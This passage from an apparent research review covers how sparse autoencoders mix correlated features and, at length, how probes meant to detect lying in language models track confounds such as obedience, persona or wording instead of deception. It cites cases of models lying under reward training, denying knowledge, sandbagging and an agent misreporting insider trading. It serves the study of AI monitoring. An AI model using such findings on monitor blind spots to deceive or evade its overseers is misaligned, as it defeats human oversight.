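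This argument explains the mixing better than its sign. It applies to an SAE without biases and predicts a positive tilt for any two features that ever occur together in this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the sign would reverse for negatively correlated features, but their proof does not show this, because both features are present with positive strength in the inputs that matter. The decoder bias in the trained SAEs is a more likely explanation. As in the one-latent case, the bias can account for each feature's average level, leaving only the departures from that average.

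In a larger test with 50 features and an average of 11 present, an SAE limited to five active latents had an error of 2.73, while the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their error at a given number of active latents, but here they would choose the SAE over the true features. Similarly, in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite with known features, stronger correlations raised the share of variation that SAEs explained but slightly lowered their accuracy as probes.

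Allowing too many active latents also mixed features, though many latents were still correct. This mixing was easier to reverse than the mixing caused by allowing too few. SAEs whose limit fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while those whose limit rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right number of active latents is around 200 to 250. Most publicly available SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The estimate rests partly on toy models with perpendicular or nearly perpendicular features, where latents overlap least near the right number. A language model's correlated features may overlap anyway, as the months did in the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, so the latents that overlap least aren't necessarily the most accurate. The better evidence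 is that probes built from a few latents were also most accurate near this number. If the estimate is right, many of the latents already named are mixtures of features.

### When recovery is possible

These results show how correlation can spoil an SAE but not how much correlation is tolerable. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that a particular training method, which fixes how often each latent activates, recovers every feature under certain conditions. One of them limits co-occurrence. For any two features i and j among n,

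P(j present given i present) must be well below 1/√n

The threshold is about 6% with 256 features and 1% with 10,000, whereas the researcher's dogs wear leashes 70% of the time. The theorem also requires that each input contain only a few features, that all features be similarly common and strong enough when present, that their directions be random, and that the SAE be very wide.

Chen and colleagues tested the co-occurrence limit with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them present at a time, and an SAE with 2,048 latents. The share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit. The theorem guarantees recovery only below the limit, so another method might tolerate more co-occurrence.

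*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a much weaker condition. The condition is that, for any two features, each appears without the other in at least some fixed share of cases. An SAE with close to the lowest possible loss and a suitable number of active latents then recovers the most common features, even when it is too small for all of them. The guarantee covers features that are sufficiently more common than all the omitted features combined.

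This is compatible with feature hedging because recovery here means a close match, not an exact one, and a closer match requires a larger gap between the features' frequencies. In the one-latent example, dogs are four times as common as leashes, and the best latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the dog direction. That is a close match by most standards, but the latent still contains some of the leash direction.

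Peng and colleagues tested their theory on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. This is evidence that SAEs find something stable, but a match only required a cosine similarity of 0.7, so a matched direction could still be heavily mixed with other features. One latent in a smaller SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which the largest SAE represented with separate latents. Peng and colleagues describe such latents as molecules, made of features that a larger SAE can separate.

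They also extended the theory to hierarchies, where it predicts that a large enough SAE has latents that activate for both the general and the specific feature. For words beginning with "a", the best latent for the general feature got worse as the SAEs grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. So some of the apparent effect of width may come from too tight a limit on active latents, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*.

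### Two hundred training runs

Most of these explanations are based on the solution with the lowest loss, on the assumption that training ends up near it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested that assumption with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features came in pairs, with one appearing only when the other did. For such a pair, theory predicts the absorbed solution, with one latent for the general feature and one for the joint direction.

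Plascencia trained 200 SAEs in ten settings. None recovered all the features, meaning that none had a separate latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to each feature. No latent merged two features. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the median feature's cosine similarity to its closest latent averaged 0.47 to 0.73 across settings. Training for twice as long in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs across 165 settings, using a more common training procedure, also produced no full recoveries and no mergers. However, a third of those SAEs had too few latents to recover every feature.

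Co-occurrence can't explain this failure, because the SAEs also recovered nothing in one of the ten settings that had no paired features. In that setting, any feature accompanied any other in only about 3% of cases, roughly half Chen and colleagues' threshold. Pairing more of the features had little effect, but it also made the dependent features much rarer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nesting.

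A more likely cause is that the SAEs were hardly sparse. Those with 256 latents had 75 to 123 active on average, even though the inputs contained at most about eight features. Some of these activations may have been tiny, since Plascencia counted a latent as active if its value was above a hundred-millionth. But with so many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct a 64-dimensional activation in many ways without matching the features. The SAE's design also matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 known features and found that three newer designs recovered almost none of them, despite explaining 67–73% of the variation. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings.

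The absence of mergers doesn't rule out hedging, because Plascencia counted a latent as a merger only if its cosine with each of the two features was at most 0.9. The hedged latent from the one-latent example had cosines of 0.96 and 0.29, so it would have passed as a successful recovery of "dog". The joint direction that absorption predicts has a cosine of 0.71 with each of two perpendicular features, so it would normally have counted as a merger, but no such latent appeared.

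Plascencia doesn't claim that training missed the minimum of the loss. The two-feature theory assumes the best possible latent values for every activation, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder, and nobody has worked out the minimum for an SAE with 256 features. But the result weakens explanations that rest on the minimum alone, because the solution that minimises the loss in a small model may not be the one a larger SAE learns. Hedging has better support, because Chanin and colleagues also trained the small SAEs and found the mixtures they expected. Even so, a researcher can't infer from the loss that her "dog" latent contains some of the leash feature.

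## A language-model test with controlled correlations

Chanin and colleagues had to look for mixed latents in Gemma without knowing its true features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided part of this problem by generating sentences with known labels. They set how often two labels occurred together, trained SAEs and probes on the sentences, and checked whether each method still distinguished the concepts. The language models stayed fixed, so the experiment varied only the probe data, not the data the models were trained on.

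### Sentences with four labels

A probabilistic grammar generated the sentences. Its rules choose a template at random and fill each slot with a random word that suits the required labels. This gave 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (past or present)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (science, news, fantasy or other)

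"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science.

By default, the four concepts were uncorrelated. To link two of them, Mueller and colleagues included more sentences with both, usually positive sentences about science, until the correlation was as close as possible to a target between 0 and 1. The test sentences had no such link, so a method that confused science with positive sentiment would score worse on them.

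The highest correlations on this scale are hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues write that sentiment stayed evenly divided in the other three domains. If so, the correlation could not exceed 0.58 even if every science sentence were positive, because many positive sentences would be about something else. Reaching 0.9 or 1 would also require removing positive sentences from the other domains. Mueller and colleagues mention subsampling, but they don't say how many of those sentences remained.

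The researchers studied two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the very small Pythia-70M, and compared linear probes with four kinds of SAE. Two were the ReLU and TopK designs. The third, SpADE, has latents that respond to how close an activation is to a learned point, instead of how far it lies along a direction. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the difference between two sentences' activations. These sentence pairs resemble the matched pairs that help a probe, but the researchers chose them at random, so most pairs differ in several concepts at once.

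### Scoring how well a method separates concepts

The recovery score, also called the mean correlation coefficient, uses one latent per concept. For each value, such as "science", the researchers found the latent whose activation correlated most with it in training. They measured that correlation again on the test sentences and averaged the results.

Three other scores start from a classifier that predicts each concept from all the latents, and from how much it relies on each one:

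- Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept.
- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one latent.
- Informativeness is the classifier's accuracy.

Suppose that half of all sentences are about science and half, independently, are positive. The table scores three imaginary SAEs.

| Latents | Recovery | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
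| One for each concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two for each concept, each active on half of its sentences | 0.58 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One for science plus positive, one for science minus positive | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third SAE mixes the concepts completely, yet it has a higher recovery score than the second, which never mixes them. Correlated test data would raise its score further. If science and positive sentiment correlated at 0.9, its first latent would correlate with each of them at 0.97. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) proved in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the recovery score of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts approaches 1. Mueller and colleagues avoided this inflation by testing on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

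### Recovery as the correlation rises

Probes recovered the concepts best, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation reached about 0.9. Scores for both probes and SpADE were stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and worsened above it. In a repeat of the test with past tense and passive voice, the probes' scores dropped sharply at correlations of 0.9 and above.

Each probe's training data had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but as with the dog photographs, this doesn't remove the correlation with a second concept. Both language models encode these four concepts very cleanly. Probes trained on them were almost perfectly accurate on their own concept and no better than chance on the others. Clean encoding also protected some probes in the toy model, so the figure of 0.5 isn't a general safety limit.

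For the SAEs, some of the decline may come from the search for the best latent. If "science" and "positive" nearly always occur together in the training sentences, the latent that correlates most with "science" there could be a clean latent for "positive".

Only the SSAE's recovery score stayed about the same all the way to a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues say that the theory behind the SSAE predicts this, but add that no method can separate fully correlated concepts without further assumptions. The score may have stayed steady because some exceptions to the correlation remained in the data, or because latents respond to particular words. "Scientist" and "remarkable" can vary separately even when the concepts behind them don't, and a latent for either word would still correlate with the right concept on the test sentences.

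The SSAE also used the models' final layer, while the other SAEs used the middle layer. This probably didn't put the other SAEs at a disadvantage, since pilot experiments suggested they would have done worse on the final layer. But because the layers differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the SSAE on differences.

The other scores help explain why the SAEs recovered concepts less well than the probes. Disentanglement and informativeness were high for every SAE, but completeness was low. Most latents helped predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers generally needed about ten latents before their performance levelled off, and for ReLU SAEs even 50 weren't enough. This too would make sense if latents respond to words, since most of the grammar's word lists have more than ten entries.

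A high disentanglement score is weaker evidence that an SAE has separated the concepts when it has far more latents than there are concepts. Joshi and colleagues built artificial representations whose units mix the concepts, and the score still rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as they increased the number of units per concept from 1.5 to 10. Their analysis doesn't cover concepts that come in categories, so these exact figures may not apply here.

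### Steering one concept at a time

A latent that detects only science might still change other things when a researcher turns it up. Mueller and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. Choose the latent that correlates most with a concept value, such as "science".
2. While the language model processes a sentence, set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data. Add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors don't affect the result.
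3. Use probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value change.

They summarised the changes in two ratios:

selectivity = effect of the latent on its own value / sum of its effects on the other concepts' values

independence = effect of the latent on its own value / sum of the effects that the other concepts' latents have on that value

Both ratios use the absolute values of the effects. Suppose the "science" latent changes the log-odds of science by 2 and the log-odds of all the voices, tenses and sentiments by a total of 4. Its selectivity is 2/4, or 0.5. If the latents for voice, tense and sentiment change the log-odds of science by a total of 1, the independence of "science" is 2/1, or 2. Neither ratio has an upper limit. A latent that affected all eleven values equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on its concept.

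The table gives the mean scores, with the highest in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
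| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept, but the side effects were large. At a selectivity of 0.29, they add up to more than three times the intended effect, or roughly 40–50% of it for each of the other values. Even the most selective latents in the ReLU SAEs had side effects that added up to two or three times the intended effect, so Mueller and colleagues are too generous to these SAEs when they call the best scores high and conclude that each design isolates at least one concept. The ReLU SAEs were also hardly sparse, with 40–50% of their latents active on a typical input, so they are a poor guide to what a well-tuned SAE can do.

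Other work suggests that most latents that detect a concept don't control it, so the researchers considered whether they had steered the wrong ones. They repeated the test with latents chosen for their influence on the final-layer probes. The effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

The apparent interference could also come from errors in the final-layer probes. Their accuracy on other concepts was no better than chance, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that the interference is real. However, accuracy on ordinary sentences doesn't guarantee that the probes are reliable when a latent is at five times its usual maximum.

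### Additive effects

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the joint effect with the sum of the latents' separate effects. The sums explained 98–100% of the variation in the joint effects, at both correlations and at steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation.

Additive effects are compatible with the low selectivity. Suppose the "positive" latent raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and the "science" latent raises them by 1. If the two together raise them by 3, their effects are additive, but the "science" latent still changes sentiment. Showing that two latents don't interact therefore doesn't show that each controls only its own concept.

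For the SSAE, additivity is almost guaranteed because the researchers steered it on the final layer, the same layer they probed. A linear probe's response to two combined changes is the sum of its responses to each. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, because half of the language model lies between the steered layer and the probes.

### The source of the interference

If co-occurrence in the SAE's training data caused the interference, selectivity and independence should fall as the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Of the twelve mean scores in the table, six fell and six rose. The ReLU scores hardly changed, while the TopK scores fell in Pythia and rose in Gemma. Interference was already widespread at a correlation of 0.1, when science and positive sentiment were almost unrelated, so most of it must have another cause.

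The averages also include voice, tense and the other domains, so they could still hide a change in the one pair of values that the researchers linked. Mueller and colleagues report that the overall pattern of side effects looked similar at both correlations. But when science and positive sentiment were fully correlated in an SAE's training data, steering one latent tended to change several concepts in the text the model wrote. Although they illustrate this with only a few examples, it suggests that co-occurrence matters more when the correlation is close to complete. It is also compatible with feature hedging, which is weakest in SAEs with many spare latents.

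The language model is a more likely source of the interference at 0.1. Both models had learned from ordinary text, and the experiment didn't change the correlations in that text. If scientific writing uses the passive more often than other writing, the model may store the two concepts in overlapping directions. Its later layers may also respond to "science" by making passive sentences more likely, which would be a correct prediction and not a fault of the SAE. The later layers can't be the whole explanation, because the SSAE's side effects appeared with no later layers in between. To test the influence of the model's own training data, researchers would have to train language models on text with different correlations.

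The grammar's sentences are far more uniform than the text SAEs normally train on, and a real model has to represent many more than four concepts. All four concepts are categorical, so the study doesn't cover properties that vary by degree. It also linked only two pairs of values, one pair at a time, whereas a concept in ordinary text correlates with many others at once.

### Changing one fact about a city

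*RAVEL*, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests whether a method can find the part of a language model's activation that holds one attribute of an entity and change that attribute without changing the others. The attributes are facts that the model learned from ordinary text. The benchmark covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

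Suppose the attribute is the continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the part of the activation thought to encode the continent with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". She then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, the isolation score is the share of other answers that stay the same, and the disentanglement score is their average. This last score measures the effects of interventions, unlike the score of the same name in the grammar study.

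Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The strongest methods used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a small set of directions so that swapping the model's activations along them between two prompts produces the desired answer. The multi-task version, MDAS, also trains the directions so that the swap leaves answers about other attributes unchanged.

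| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that changed nothing would score about 50%, with almost perfect isolation and almost no intended changes. The SAE therefore did very poorly, and even the best method fell far short of complete control. The SAE's latents may not be the only cause of its poor result, because the test did not add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

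Later SAEs have not clearly solved this. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that some designs match or exceed its own score only with more than 1,000 latents active at once. In *C²R* (2026), a new training penalty reduced both feature absorption and the splitting of concepts across latents, but the score on *RAVEL* stayed about the same, so reducing these two problems evidently doesn't make attributes easier to change separately.

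Training on the intended answers still helps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) trained a set of directions on the language model's own answer probabilities instead of known correct answers. This method did better than almost all the other published methods on *RAVEL*, but worse than DAS for every model and attribute measured. The paper attributes the gap to the model spreading its probability over many possible answers on this task.

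Some pairs of attributes are harder to separate than others. When Huang and colleagues swapped the continent directions that DAS had found, the timezone also changed in 62% of cases. MDAS largely corrected this, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with these same pairs, which suggests that the cause is in the model and not in any one method.

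Correlation alone doesn't predict which pairs are difficult. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both take the same kind of number as an answer, and the model may handle them similarly. Country and language are closely linked in the world, and the model may work out a city's language from its country. If it does, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language from "French" to "Japanese", but the isolation score counts this as a failure.

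## Probes for lying and deception that track something else

Lying is harder to label than the attributes of cities in *RAVEL*, which anyone can check in an atlas. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and nobody can look up what a language model believes. Researchers still want probes for lying, because a probe takes little compute to run and might catch lies that can't be detected from the text alone. They usually score these probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every lie below every honest answer.

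### What the training examples leave open

False statements differ from true ones in other ways besides truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that natural text confounds truth with style, topic and how often things are mentioned. Developers also train chat models to be honest, so a false answer is often one the model was unlikely to give. Some probe training sets pair a request for a fact with a false answer, so the false answers also disobey the request. Others use prompts that tell the model to lie, so the lies and the honest answers follow different kinds of prompt.

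*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies probes trained on data in which the prompt completely predicts the label. The two examples in each training pair contain the same unfinished answer, such as "The blue whale is the". They differ in the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), which tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and each example is labelled "honest" or "deceptive" to match. The researchers supply the answer and leave out its last few tokens, so the model hasn't told a lie in either case. A probe can separate the two examples by detecting an intention to deceive, but it can also do so by detecting the word "deceptive" or that the model is playing a disreputable character.

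A probe trained only on honest behaviour may track the answer a model is supposed to give rather than the truth. In a game from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model should tell an ally whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. The true bit and the required answer always match on the ally's turns, so a probe trained only on those turns could be tracking either. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward lied to the rival every time, and on the rival's turns the ally-trained probe's AUROC for the true bit fell to 0.006. The true bit could still be read from the same activations, since a probe trained on both kinds of turn scored 1.000 on them.

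That second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. And the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Even so, good validation scores didn't show what a probe measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on new ally turns but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival turns.

### Fifteen personas that deny the facts

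In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of what earlier probes track. They gave three language models system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther, five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as a persona. A person reviewed the resulting 8,916 responses.

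They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To establish that belief, they sampled five assistant answers to each question and discarded questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts.

In this dataset, too, the system prompt predicts the label. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the model answers no under an assistant prompt and yes under a conspiracy theorist prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the conspiracy theorist prompt, so the examples differ only in the answer. In this version, the true answer goes against the persona and is less likely than the false one.

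They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two forms. When each answer followed its own prompt, most had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. Under the shared persona prompt, two of these fell below chance. One of the two, which reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", dropped from 0.901 to 0.328.

The drop could have come from using answers that the model wouldn't have written itself, but a control makes this unlikely. When both answers followed the helpful assistant's prompt instead, the false answer was the one out of place, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991. All the probes averaged 0.80, compared with 0.68 under the persona prompt.

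### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests that each set truth against another property:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which false answers earn points, and nearly all its earlier answers are false. By the last question, the false answer is more likely than the true one in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says the reply may agree or disagree with her, so saying 42 breaks no instruction.
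- **Compliance.** The model must answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13), which breaks the rule, and the false one as [11], which obeys it. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket gives nothing away.

The table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, where high scores mean that the probe ranks answers by truth.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
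|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, main direction of difference | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
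| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

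Every earlier probe failed at least one test. All but one scored below chance on the compliance test, most of them close to 0, so they ranked answers by whether they obeyed the formatting rule rather than by whether they were true. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, ranked every pair backwards on the persona belief test.

The compliance result is less general than it appears from the Llama scores. On Gemma 4 31B, five of the nine earlier versions scored above chance on the compliance test. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests on that model, with scores of 0.99 or more, but scored only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. None of the three confounds appears to explain this, so von Klinski and colleagues expect that there are others still to be found.

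High scores on the likelihood test also need careful interpretation. In the example that von Klinski and colleagues print, each question comes with a line stating the correct answer, so a probe could pass by checking whether the reply matches that line. A low score is more informative, because it shows that the probe followed something other than truth even when the prompt gave the correct answer.

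When a model says something false, the likelihood of its wording can rise or fall. In the persona data, the true answer was more likely than the false one in 83% of pairs when each followed its own prompt. But *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that some instructions to state falsehoods made one model more certain of its wording and another less certain. A probe that tracks likelihood could therefore appear to detect lies in one model and reverse the labels in another.

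### Training on true answers that disobey

The new probe is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In two thirds of the training data, the user asks for a fact and the model answers with a true or false statement, with or without a "not". In the remaining third, the model is asked a question and instructed to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest although it disobeys the instruction. "No" is labelled a lie, even though the model gives it more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

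With these examples included, a probe can no longer label every example correctly by detecting obedience alone. Truth and obedience are still correlated, and if a false statement counts as disobeying a request for a fact, they agree in two thirds of the data. The examples therefore meet a weaker condition than the balancing that removes a leash from a difference of means, but it was enough for the compliance test.

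Reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the end of the statement, raised the plain-text probe's score under the shared persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898, but its compliance score rose only to 0.164. Adding the disobedient examples to the chat version of that probe raised the persona score from 0.885 to 0.976 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. Leaving out the chemical symbols made almost no difference, so the extra topic wasn't responsible.

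Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores on the confound tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data so that the probe would pass. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 on all three models, with or without a shared prompt. But on Gemma 3 27B with the shared persona prompt, it scored 0.900, while the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.934. The new probe did worst on fictional personas, and its score on Gemma for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model may have mixed facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

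### Sarcasm, rehearsals and translations

A probe can also flag deception when there is none. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of the earlier probes on harmless answers from Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on role-play with a motive to lie. All the answers counted as honest, so every flag was a false positive.

| Task | False-positive rate |
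|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% |
| A game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual statements | 87–100% |
| An actor reciting a lie from a script | 87–100% |
| Translating or paraphrasing someone else's lie | Below 36% |
| Speaking as an alien new to Earth | Below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% (instructions), 96% (role-play) |

In the recital task, the model plays a student who says that a grandmother had urgent surgery. The probes treated the line much like a real excuse. They failed less badly on translation, although the translated text also contained a lie, so deceptive content in the answer isn't enough by itself to set off these probes reliably. The rate for the alien may be low for a simpler reason, since in the example that Gupta and colleagues give, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

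They conclude that these probes respond to falsehood, role-play or the topic of deception instead of an intention to deceive. That is well supported for these two probes, but some of the alarms count as errors only because the probes are meant to detect intention. Sarcastic and "wrong answers only" replies contain statements that the model would reject as an assistant, so a probe meant to detect all such statements should flag them.

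### One probe for each kind of deception

If the training prompt determines what a probe learns, changing the prompt should affect the probe's performance more than changing anything else. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts in the answers, the layer and the tokens the probes read. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma.

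They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the usual prompt averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset in hindsight gave 0.797. The largest gain came on questions where the model had been pressured to deny facts it had learned, where a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

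Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and training a probe for it, instead of looking for one universal detector. Picking the best of 16 probes after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, because the best one will look good partly by luck. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. On newly generated examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the usual one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but was among the top three for only eight.

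Natarajan and colleagues interpret the importance of the prompt as a sign that probes detect deceptive intent. But the prompt would be equally important if the probes detected features of the instruction, because only the instruction differs between the two halves of a training pair. One of their examples supports this second explanation. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, even by omitting information. When the model answered truthfully about faults in the 737 MAX, the usual probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies didn't. The researchers suggest that the usual probe may react to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie, which would be another case of the compliance confound.

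### Keeping only the components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove misleading information from the activations before training the probe. They trained on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested on other kinds of deception. They found the top 100 principal components of the training activations, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most, and then used labels from the test datasets to search for the components that transferred best. A role-play probe using between 8 and 15 of these components performed almost as well as one trained on the test data.

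A real monitor wouldn't have those labels, so they also asked a language model to choose the components. It read the training examples at both ends of each component, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to help elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components did better on both of the harder tests.

| Test | All activations | 19 chosen components | Search using test labels | Gap closed |
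|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trading agent reporting on its use of inside information | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Deliberately poor performance on a task | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The components that mattered most to the ordinary probe didn't transfer well, and their descriptions were mostly about surface features such as an explicit "No". This supports the idea that the probe had learned patterns specific to its training set. But transfer alone doesn't prove that a component represents deception, because a confound can transfer too. One component that helped on both harder tests distinguishes denying or deflecting from giving details. Honest people also deny things, but a probe for denial will score well on any dataset where liars do most of the denying. The evidence also comes from only one model and one training set.

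### A lie and an honest answer in the same words

The clearest way to remove such a cue is to compare lies with honest answers that have the same wording. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Lies* with models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, almost all the lies in this dataset were denials, so checking only for a denial detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations.

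They tested directions computed from role-play, each a difference of means between deceptive and honest personas. A direction built from roles about knowing and denying flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. When they kept only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer," the main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, while 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733.

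A direction for knowledge did somewhat better. Al Zami and colleagues found it by taking 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, following both sets with the same scripted denials, and comparing the activations. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat the random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The denials were the same but the questions differed, so the direction may partly reflect which questions a model tends to know about. None of the six detectors they compared would reliably detect lies, because with a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, each caught less than half of the lies on every model.

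More varied training data may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) target statements that the model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a statement, and controlled for length and number of messages. Many transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply may be true or false whether or not the original answer was honest. A probe can't succeed on these transcripts by detecting an earlier lie or a particular reply.

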